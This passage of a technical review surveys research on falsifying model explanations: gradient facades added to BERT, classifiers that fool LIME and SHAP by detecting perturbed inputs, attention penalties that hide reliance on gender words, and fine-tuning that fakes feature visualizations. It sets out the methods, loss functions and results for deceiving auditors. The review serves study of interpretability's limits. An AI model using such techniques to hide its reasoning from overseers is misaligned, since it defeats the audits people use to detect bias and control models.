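An auditor would quickly notice a heat map that never changes, so Viering and colleagues built another version in which a small network with random weights generates a different picture for each photograph. Because this network's contribution varies, they passed it through a sawtooth function before adding it to every class score. The sawtooth never rises above 0.01, so the scores hardly change, but its slope of 100 changes their gradients enormously. Accuracy stayed at 71.592%. This version also uses the softmax loophole, so an auditor could expose it by computing the map from the probabilities.

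They also built a network whose heat maps are normal unless the photograph contains a small smiley sticker. When it does, the heat map highlights the sticker, but the prediction is the same as the original network's. Someone who tests the explanations only on ordinary photographs would not find anything wrong.

The cost in all these cases is a changed architecture, with an extra feature map and, in the later versions, additional branches.

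### A facade for language models

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, applied a similar idea to the transformer BERT. In preliminary experiments, retraining the model directly "noticeably degraded" its accuracy on language tasks, though they give no figures. So they left the original model alone and trained a second, smaller transformer, which they call a facade.

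Wang and colleagues measured a token's share of the importance as

aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

where xᵢ is the vector for token i, L is the loss for the model's own prediction and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of L with respect to xᵢ. They trained the facade to minimize

−1000 × (sum of aᵢ over the chosen tokens) − (entropy of the facade's predictions)

The first term makes the gradient large at the chosen tokens. The second term raises the entropy of the facade's predictions, which makes all answers about equally likely. Wang and colleagues then added the facade's outputs to BERT's. These nearly uniform outputs hardly affect the combined model's prediction, but the facade's large gradients dominate the combined gradient. The theorem on off-data gradients explains why this is possible.

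They built one facade that shifts importance to the first token and another that shifts it to stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". The last two columns of the table show how often such a token received the most importance. For question answering, accuracy means exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

| Task and chosen token | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ranked first before | Ranked first after |
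|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first token | 92.7% | 92.8% | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| Sentiment, stop words | 92.7% | 92.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| Inference, first token | 90.7% | 90.5% | 0.6% | 98.3% |
| Inference, stop words | 90.7% | 90.4% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Question answering, first token | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.5% | 49.0% |
| Question answering, stop words | 77.0% | 73.4% | 12.1% | 40.8% |

The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% of the time for inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. By itself, the first-token facade classified sentiment correctly only 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The merged model also contains the original BERT model intact, so there is little doubt that the predictions come from the original. This is stronger evidence of decoupling than Heo and colleagues could get from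 their pixel-removal test.

The exception was question answering, where the stop-word facade reduced exact match by 3.6 points and stop words still ranked first for fewer than half of the inputs. As with DenseNet121, accuracy fell most where the manipulation was least effective.

The accuracy figures also leave out the size of the merged model. BERT-base, the version that Wang and colleagues started with, represents each token with 768 numbers. The facade adds 256, for a total of 1,024, the same as BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. A developer could take advantage of this by presenting the merged model as an ordinary BERT-large. The merged weight matrices have the form

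[ W_original  0 ]
[ 0  W_facade ]

and the blocks of zeros would give the trick away. Wang and colleagues suggest shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros. In preliminary experiments this did not affect the output, but they did not study how well it hides the facade.

A developer can reuse a facade on more than one model. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians so that the model would rely heavily on gender. They then attached the stop-word facade from the sentiment task. The importance of pronouns such as "he" and "her" fell from 15% above that of an average token to 56% below it, and accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%.

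Other tools that use gradients failed too. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important token as long as the prediction stays the same, and the remaining tokens are supposed to be the ones that matter. In sentiment analysis, the share of stop words among the remaining tokens rose from 21.7% to 61.5%.

### Explanations from altered inputs

LIME and SHAP use altered copies of an input instead of gradients. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on many such copies, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For tabular data, LIME makes the copies by adding random noise to the input's features. SHAP replaces some of the features with typical values from the data and weights the copies by a rule from game theory.

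Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that the altered copies often look unlike real data. They combined a biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ, and added a detector that decides which of them answers:

output = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The detector was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, which they trained to tell real inputs from altered ones.

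Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the first two, the biased classifier used only race, and the harmless one used an artificial feature unrelated to race. For the loans, the biased classifier used only gender, and the harmless one used the size of the installments relative to income.

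LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. In one example from COMPAS, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for the artificial feature went from 0 to 0.42. Hiding the bias from SHAP was harder. For 84% of the defendants and all of the communities, SHAP no longer ranked race first, and for 85% of the loan applicants, it no longer ranked gender first. When the harmless classifier used two artificial features instead of one, the rates for race fell to 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities.

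Accuracy would be a strange way to measure the cost here, because the biased classifiers weren't designed to be accurate. Slack and colleagues instead measured how often the combined model agreed with the biased classifier on real test cases:

| Dataset | Agreement, model built against LIME | Agreement, model built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 75% |
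| German loans | 100% | 80% |

To deceive SHAP, the combined model had to change up to a quarter of the decisions it was supposed to preserve. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes these results as a complete deception of both methods with a minimal loss of accuracy, which is roughly true only of LIME. The percentages are imprecise because the test sets for communities and loans contained only about 200 and 100 cases, but the gap between LIME and SHAP is too large to be due to chance.

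The gap probably comes from the detector. SHAP makes copies of a real data point by keeping some of its features and filling in the rest with typical values, so the copies can resemble real data. A detector sensitive enough to catch them will also mistake some real data points for copies and pass them to the harmless classifier. This must have happened to at least 25% of the communities, and possibly more, since the two classifiers sometimes give the same answer.

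Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's quality on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of altered inputs the detector catches with the share of inputs it flags that are actually altered, and a perfect detector scores 1. LIME revealed the bias until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then abruptly failed. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but the bias disappeared completely from its explanations only when the detector was very accurate. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results.

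The models built to deceive LIME did not work against SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP worked against LIME only some of the time.

### Hiding one feature from six methods

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, managed to mislead several methods at once with a single penalty. They trained networks on the COMPAS data, the German loan data and two other datasets, about incomes and bank customers. They then retrained each network for 100 steps to minimize

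task loss + 3 × (average over the training data of |∂L/∂xⱼ|)

where L is the task loss for one person and xⱼ is a sensitive feature, such as gender, race or age. The penalty makes the loss insensitive to small changes in that feature.

The feature then dropped in the rankings of six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, although the penalty involved only the plain gradient. For gender in the income data, the average rank went from 4.4 to 10.6 with LIME and from 4.5 to 12.0 with SHAP, where 13 is last. LIME put gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before the retraining and about 29 after it.

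Dimanov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as small, but many more predictions changed than the drop suggests. On the test data, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, depending on the dataset and the feature, while 7% to 19% of the predictions changed. When they hid race in COMPAS, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and 18.4% of the predictions changed. There are only two possible answers, so every changed prediction went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This means about 10.5% of the defendants went from a right prediction to a wrong one, and about 7.8% went the other way.

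It is also unclear how much of the change was decoupling. A network's gradient with respect to gender can be zero for every real person even if the network treats men and women differently. If gender is coded as 0 or 1, the output can be flat near both values and jump somewhere in between. Dimanov and colleagues found that their retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which is evidence that the retrained networks still used the feature.

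But LIME and SHAP test larger changes than the gradient does, so they should often detect such a jump. The sensitive feature also fell in their rankings, which suggests that the networks relied on it less than before. Dimanov and colleagues plotted the average output against the feature and found that the relationship could change considerably. Six measures of fairness showed no consistent pattern. Some networks became fairer after the retraining and others less fair, although the explanations made the sensitive feature look unimportant in all of them.

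## How much accuracy does it cost to falsify attention weights?

In most experiments, falsifying attention weights has lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, even though attention weights, unlike saliency maps, contribute to the prediction. Changing them changes the numbers that later layers receive. The largest losses came from small networks. Two that classify sentiment lost 16 and 22 points of accuracy, and the F1 score of one that detects diabetes from hospital notes fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when nearly all of its attention had to move.

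### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether different attention weights would have changed a model's prediction. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

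"Attention is not Explanation" changed only the attention weights, one text at a time, and left the rest of each trained network as it was. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. The paper then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value for classification. For one negative movie review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the output was 0.01 both times.

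Simple algebra shows why this is easy. Let hₜ be the vector for word t, aₜ its weight and θ the parameters of the last layer. A classifier with two classes computes

score = θ · Σₜ aₜhₜ = Σₜ aₜsₜ, where sₜ = θ · hₜ

The new weights must add up to one and give the same score. That makes two equations, but an average review in the IMDb movie dataset has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Suppose a text has four words with s = 2, 2, 1 and 3. The score is 2 if the first word has all the weight, if the second word has all of it, or if the last two words have half each.

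The search didn't always succeed. One task was to recognize from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. For patients who did, altering the attention weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, and Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters. They had also chosen new weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a network's attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

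Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 with ordinary attention to 0.960 with equal weights. Changing the weights without changing the prediction proves little on such a task, and they dropped both news datasets from their later experiments.

### Training a model to produce different weights

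To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention weights. It minimized

difference in outputs − λ × KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new weights are from the original ones. The same parameters now had to produce the weights for every text.

They reported the distance between the two sets of weights on another scale, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to ln 2 (about 0.693). If a share m of the weight moves from words that lose all their weight to words that had none, the divergence is 0.693 × m. A divergence of 0.4 therefore corresponds to moving about 58% of the weight that way.

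The table gives F1 on the four remaining datasets. Anemia also uses hospital notes, and SST consists of single sentences from movie reviews. The second column is for the control with λ = 0, the third for the best network with a divergence above 0.4, and the fourth for the network with the largest λ.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | Best with divergence above 0.4 | Largest λ | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
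| Diabetes | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.643 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

Moving more than half of the attention weight barely reduced accuracy on any of the four datasets. Moving nearly all of it reduced accuracy substantially on the diabetes dataset, where the network did worse than one that gave every word the same weight. Shifting weight away from the informative words can evidently do more harm than weighting all words equally.

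Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the new weights still identified useful words. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and combines the results with fixed weights taken from another model. With the original IMDb weights, its F1 was 0.905. With weights from a network trained at λ = 0.001, its F1 was 0.700, below the 0.863 it reached with equal weights. The new weights also performed much worse than the original ones on diabetes and SST, but not on anemia.

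They took this as evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter. It is also evidence that the manipulated weights were misleading, because the IMDb network that produced the poor guide had an F1 of 0.905 itself and so must have used information that its weights didn't show.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that very different weights may be another valid explanation. This is possible, especially for anemia, where the new weights guided the simpler network just as well. The paper also criticizes requiring the second network to copy the first one's outputs, including its mistakes, because this may push both networks toward the same patterns in the data. The experiment could then overstate how hard it is to find different weights.

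*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to extend the method to question answering and inference didn't produce different attention weights.

### Hiding the words that matter

A developer who wants to hide a bias doesn't need to change all the weights, only those on the words that would reveal it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to do this. They made a list of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the task loss:

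−λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 when the forbidden words receive 99% of the attention weight, 0.69 when they receive half, and 0.01 when they receive 1%. The penalty does not discourage the network from using these words in some other way.

To find out whether a network still used them, Pruthi and colleagues chose or built tasks that are hard without them:

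- **Occupation.** As in the facade experiment, the network tells surgeons from physicians by their biographies, and the data contain few female surgeons and few male physicians. The forbidden words are gender words such as "she" and "Mr."
- **Gender.** The network labels Wikipedia biographies as male or female. The labels came from the pronouns, and the pronouns were the forbidden words.
- **Sentiment.** Each SST sentence is followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. All the words of the review are forbidden, so the permitted words say nothing about its sentiment.
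- **Admission.** The network predicts from a reference letter whether a university accepted the student. The forbidden words are the student's rank and percentile, which appear at the end of the letter.

The experiments used three kinds of network: Embedding, a BiLSTM and BERT. Embedding, the simplest, applies attention directly to the word vectors, with no earlier layer in which words could affect one another. BERT has 12 attention heads in each layer, and the version in the table penalizes the average across those heads.

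The column "Words removed" gives the accuracy of a network trained without the forbidden words. The manipulated networks had λ = 0.1.

| Task and network | Words removed | Ordinary accuracy | Manipulated accuracy | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, Embedding | 93.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 4.6% |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 0.08% |
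| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 0.01% |
| Gender, Embedding | 66.8% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | under 0.001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.8% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, Embedding | 48.9% | 70.7% | 67.9% | 48.4% | 36.4% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 77.7% | 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 59.0% | under 0.01% |
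| Admission, Embedding | 74.2% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Admission, BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Admission, BERT | 68.2% | 74.7% | 76.2% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence of decoupling. BERT put almost no attention on pronouns but was 99.9% accurate, compared with 72.8% when the pronouns were missing. The occupation task shows a gap in the same direction, but of only 2.2 points, or about 110 of the 5,037 test biographies.

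An auditor could check each attention head separately instead of averaging over them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also penalized only the head with the most attention on forbidden words. On the occupation task, that head's attention on gender words fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%.

The BiLSTM for admissions is a counterexample. At λ = 0.1 it kept most of its accuracy, but its attention on the rank and percentile hardly fell. At λ = 1 that attention almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 74.2%, slightly below that of the BiLSTM that never saw these words. The model trained at λ = 1 had probably stopped using them, in which case its low attention weights on them were faithful.

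The findings of Pruthi and colleagues are easier to reconcile with those of Wiegreffe and Pinter than *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) suggests by describing them as contradictory. Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the weights away from the original ones everywhere, while Pruthi and colleagues let the network keep its weight on any useful word that wasn't forbidden. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that large changes could leave accuracy intact, and they saw substantial losses in accuracy only when nearly all the weight had to move.

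### Why did the sentiment networks lose accuracy?

The sentiment BiLSTM lost 16.3 points of accuracy at λ = 0.1. The Embedding network lost less, but over a third of its attention remained on the review. At λ = 1 its accuracy was 48.4%, about the same as guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that these networks had too few parameters to satisfy both parts of the loss.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, tested this explanation in an independent replication and found that longer word vectors didn't help. At λ = 0.1, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 65.1% with vectors of 128 numbers, 65.4% with 256 and 62.3% with 512, compared with about 76% without the penalty.

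They suggest instead that the network had no other source of information because the entire review was forbidden. In the occupation task, a network can still use permitted words that hint at gender, such as first names. But these hints can't explain the accuracy that the manipulated occupation networks kept, because the networks trained without gender words had the same hints and did worse.

A lack of permitted clues also can't fully explain the loss of accuracy on sentiment, because BERT kept its accuracy on the same data. BERT had a way around the penalty. Its classifier reads the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, and this token gathers information from the other tokens in all 12 layers. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original researchers that the penalty covered only this token's attention in the last layer. The token could therefore gather information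 about the review's sentiment in the first 11 layers and retain it. Neither group tested whether BERT did this, but it would explain why the penalty reduced its accuracy so little.

When Habacker and colleagues ran the original code, they got similar results for all three kinds of network. They couldn't repeat the admissions experiment because the letters were private. They also wrote their own version of BERT, which was less robust on sentiment. At λ = 1, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 85.4% with the average penalty, and from 91.1% to 86.0% with the penalty on the most affected head. They suspect that small differences in the training settings caused this, so the loss of accuracy may depend on details unrelated to attention.

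### Two workarounds

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which a network can use a word while giving it almost no attention.

A BiLSTM can move information from one word to a neighboring word before attention is applied. In "she practices medicine", the vector for "practices" depends on the words around it, so it can also record that the sentence contains "she". Attending to "practices" can then provide the gender without any attention on the pronoun. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the BiLSTM trained to identify gender. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly.

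In this case the weights accurately measure how much of each vector enters the sum, but people misread them by assuming that the vector at a word's position represents only that word. This assumption can also be wrong in an ordinary BiLSTM, which mixes information from other words into each vector. On IMDb, Jain and Wallace found a rank correlation between attention weights and gradients of about 0.37 for BiLSTMs and about 0.65 for networks that process each word separately, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They suspected that the mixing caused the difference. When the penalty is added, the model can lower its training loss by exploiting this mixing.

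The Embedding network can't mix words before attention, so it uses longer vectors instead. What a word adds to the weighted sum is its weight times its vector. If one entry of the vector for "she" is 2 and the word has a weight of 0.5, it contributes

0.5 × 2 = 1

If training lowers the weight to 0.005 and raises the entry to 200, the contribution is

0.005 × 200 = 1

The later layer receives the same number, but judging by its weight, the word looks a hundred times less important. In the real network, the vectors for pronouns grew considerably during training. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the network had depended on the tiny weights that remained. The BiLSTM's word vectors didn't grow like this, presumably because the BiLSTM could already pass the information to neighboring words.

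Lengthening the vectors probably works better for a few pronouns than for a whole review. The Embedding network computes a word's attention score from its vector alone, so "the" gets the same score in the review as in the Wikipedia sentence. To keep weight off the review, the network has to lower the scores of nearly every word that reviewers use, and then lengthen the vectors of all those that carry sentiment. This may be why it did so badly on that task.

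### Translation and copying

Attention weights in a translation network often show which source word each translated word came from. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network to translate English image captions into German while forbidding attention to those source words. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

| Network | BLEU | Attention on the matching source words |
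|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Manipulated, λ = 0.1 | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Manipulated, λ = 1 | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Equal weights | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 14.9 | – |

At the strongest penalty, the network lost 3.8 points of BLEU, about a sixth of its score. It still did better than networks with equal weights or no attention, so its misplaced attention was useful. Habacker and colleagues found nearly the same loss, with the score falling from 24.9 to 21.1.

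Pruthi and colleagues also trained networks to copy a sequence, reverse it, or swap neighboring pairs, artificial tasks in which the correct source token is always known. Most manipulated networks were at least 99.8% accurate. Some attended to a position one or two away from the correct token, where the vector evidently held information about that token. Others put all their attention on the first position. The workaround depended on the random seed used for training.

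In the copying task at λ = 1, accuracy averaged 92.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so at least one run must have scored well below the average. Habacker and colleagues got 99.9% with hardly any variation.

### How the choice of checkpoint limits the reported cost

The losses in classification accuracy look so small partly because of how Pruthi and colleagues chose which networks to report. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network) after every pass through the training data, and considered only those whose accuracy on the development data (examples set aside for such choices) was within 2% of the original. From these they chose the one with the least attention on forbidden words and measured its accuracy on the test data.

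A network chosen this way can't lose more than 2% accuracy on the development data, even if the penalty reduced accuracy much more at other points in training. The drop in accuracy on the test data will usually be about as small. When the drop is capped and the manipulation is difficult, attention doesn't fall, as with the BiLSTM for admissions.

The sentiment BiLSTM doesn't fit the rule. It lost 16.3 points on the test data, which is far too much to be a chance difference between samples of about 900 and 1,800 sentences. Perhaps no checkpoint met the condition. Habacker and colleagues learned that the original researchers had applied the rule by hand after ten passes, so the original researchers may have made an exception.

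The rule suits a study of dishonest developers, who can discard their failures. It is less informative about a company that adds an attention penalty for good reasons and uses the final network. Estimating how much accuracy such a company would lose requires the accuracy of every checkpoint, or at least of the last one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar selection when they reported the highest F1 among networks with a divergence above 0.4. They also published the results for every λ they tried, and F1 for diabetes fell to 0.643 at the strongest setting.

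### Do people believe the false weights?

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies and a BiLSTM's prediction of each person's occupation, with the words that received the most attention highlighted. Each student saw 50 examples from an ordinary network, 50 from one trained with the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter, and 50 from one trained with the new penalty. All three networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

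The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions. For both manipulated networks, the figure was zero.

They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The average was 3.00 for the ordinary weights, 2.67 for those trained with the new penalty and 1.00 for those trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. That method usually put all the weight on a single uninformative word, which looked suspicious, while the new penalty left weight on sensible words such as "medicine".

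The students agreed almost perfectly, and unsurprisingly didn't suspect gender when no gender word was highlighted. But each gave only one rating per network, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is a single point in total across three people. Habacker and colleagues considered the study too small to be worth repeating.

### Newer experiments

An honest developer might train attention weights to make them easier to understand. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, added a term to the loss that rewarded BiLSTMs when their weights resembled people's highlighting of the text. The resemblance increased, and performance held up on hate speech and restaurant reviews but fell on an inference task. Another version, which pushed the weights to concentrate on a few words, reduced the F-score on the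 inference task from 0.815 to about 0.793.

Nguyen and colleagues measured whether the weights looked convincing to people, but not whether the predictions depended on the highlighted words. Some of the improvement could therefore come from unintentionally decoupling the weights from the predictions. They used only BiLSTMs because early trials with networks like BERT suggested they were unlikely to find a single layer or head with convincing weights.

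Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" in larger transformers, with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They did this while the models were running, without any training. The average attention weight on such tokens increased by 16% to 24%.

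GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters did not get significantly better at using earlier text. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly canceled out. The largest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, got worse, but only two runs were done. The change in attention was also much smaller than in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose only from 1.13% to 1.31%, and Dangal and Shakya checked this only for tokens five positions back. The experiment suggests that predictions can be insensitive to modest changes in attention, but it doesn't show how much accuracy such a model would lose if it were trained to hide its reliance on a particular word.

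Attention weights can still be informative when nobody has trained them to mislead. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict how much a language model's answer would change if they deleted parts of the text before it. A plain average over all attention heads was often quite inaccurate. They then learned a coefficient for each head from examples in which they had actually deleted text:

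importance of a passage = Σ (coefficient of head × that head's attention to the passage)

This predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every new answer. So some heads' weights track what the answer depends on, at least in models whose training objective had no term for attention. Pruthi and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on attention weights needs to know what objective the developer used.

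## Can pictures of what a neuron detects be falsified too?

Saliency maps and attention weights describe one prediction at a time. To show what a single neuron responds to in general, researchers often use pictures of the inputs that activate it most. A developer can falsify these pictures too. In large image networks, doing so has usually lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, though it isn't always clear that the neuron kept its original role.

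### Two ways to picture a neuron

A neuron's output is a function f(x) of the network's input x. Feature visualization searches for the x that maximizes f(x). In an image network, f often stands for a whole channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places and together produce one feature map.

One version searches a dataset and shows the ten or so images with the highest f. The other creates a synthetic image by starting from random noise, computing how f changes with each pixel, adjusting the pixels slightly to raise f, and repeating many times. This alone tends to produce a fine-grained pattern that people can't interpret, so programs also shift, scale or rotate the image a little between steps.

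A visual circuit shows how a channel computes its feature from earlier channels. For example, a channel that detects round objects with an axis might combine earlier channels that detect curves and vertical lines. Diagrams of these circuits usually represent each channel by its synthetic image.

Synthetic images look nothing like photographs, and training does little to determine how a network behaves away from real data. A neuron can therefore respond to one thing in photographs and to something else in the images that the search passes through. Circuit diagrams that use synthetic images have the same weakness. Dataset images don't, but only ten are shown out of perhaps a million, so a developer may be able to replace them without changing much else.

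### Adding parts that photographs don't activate

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a donut. They took an existing feather unit F and donut unit D, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the visualization search. Their circuit in effect computes

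A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

where k is a very large number and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a photograph, E = 1, so the second term is zero and A = F. During the search, E = 0 and A = D.

They did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 69.15% to 68.74%, because E was right only 99.49% of the time. They could also make a unit show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa, by storing that picture in an extra filter.

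Another of their methods needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite a neuron much more strongly than photographs do, so they added a term to each neuron's output that is zero unless the neuron's activation exceeds a level that photographs don't reach. During the search for an image that strongly excites the neuron, this term switches on and dominates the output. With this change, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same synthetic image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

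The evidence that the original neurons kept their role is very strong here, because they are still in the network and their outputs pass through unchanged whenever the added parts are off. The drawback is that the architecture changes, as it does with the parts added to falsify saliency maps.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated Inception-V1. They compared the activations produced by a class's synthetic image with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those produced by photographs of different classes. Synthetic images may therefore reveal little about how the network processes photographs, even when the developer is honest.

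They also proved a more general limit. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which images produce the two extremes. The output could be close to 0 for almost all other images, or close to 1 for almost all of them. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the output from the two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. The pictures may still be informative for the networks people actually train.

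### Retraining a network without adding anything

*Don't trust your eyes* left open whether a developer could do this with a standard architecture. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues did it by fine-tuning. They needed to know roughly where the search starts. They then sampled points q on the way from there to a target picture t, and trained the neuron so that its gradient at each point was γ(t − q), which points straight at the target. A search with step size ε then moves from q to

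q + εγ(t − q)

If εγ = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of it is left.

A preservation term kept the activations in the neuron's layer close to their original values on real images. The total loss was α times this term plus 1 − α times the manipulation term, so a smaller α gives more weight to changing the picture.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make the synthetic image for the "wolf spider" neuron of a ResNet-50 show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The table gives the network's ImageNet accuracy, how well the neuron's output separates wolf spiders from other images, and how similar the synthetic image is to the target, as measured by CLIP, a separate image model.

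| α | Accuracy | AUROC for wolf spiders | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 52.09% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 30.19% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.61 | 0.53 |

At α = 0.64, the synthetic image had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the target's composition. More pressure soon greatly reduced accuracy for little gain, and extreme pressure ruined both the network and the picture.

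The neuron still detected wolf spiders at α = 0.64, but its role had changed slightly. About 72 of the 100 test images that activated it most were the same as before, and a photograph of a Dalmatian had moved to first place. The AUROC of 1.00 doesn't reflect this change because it is a rounded average over very many comparisons.

Larger networks tended to be easier to manipulate, and they lost less accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the picture of what the cat neuron detects show a goldfish in networks of 16 sizes. The smallest network lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, and its picture still resembled the goldfish less than any other network's did. The four widest networks lost between 2 and 5 points.

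They also built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualized the direction for assault rifles in the original model's activations would see a rifle, and could then discover that this direction counted against a weapon label. After the manipulation, the auditor would see a penguin. The model still misclassified every assault rifle, and the share of other weapons it recognized fell from 99.3% to 98.0%. The direction still separated assault rifles from other images with an AUROC of 1.00, and about 91 of its top 100 images were unchanged.

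### Replacing the top images from a dataset

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues falsified the dataset version with the same kind of fine-tuning that Heo and colleagues used for saliency maps. Their "push-down" attack lowers a channel's response to its top ten images, and their "push-up" attack makes the channel respond more strongly to chosen decoys, such as goldfish, than to any other image.

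Falsifying the picture of a single channel is almost too easy a test, because deleting one channel of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers therefore attacked every channel in a layer at once. They also checked whether the channels had exchanged roles, which would change every picture but leave the layer's features intact, and found little sign of it.

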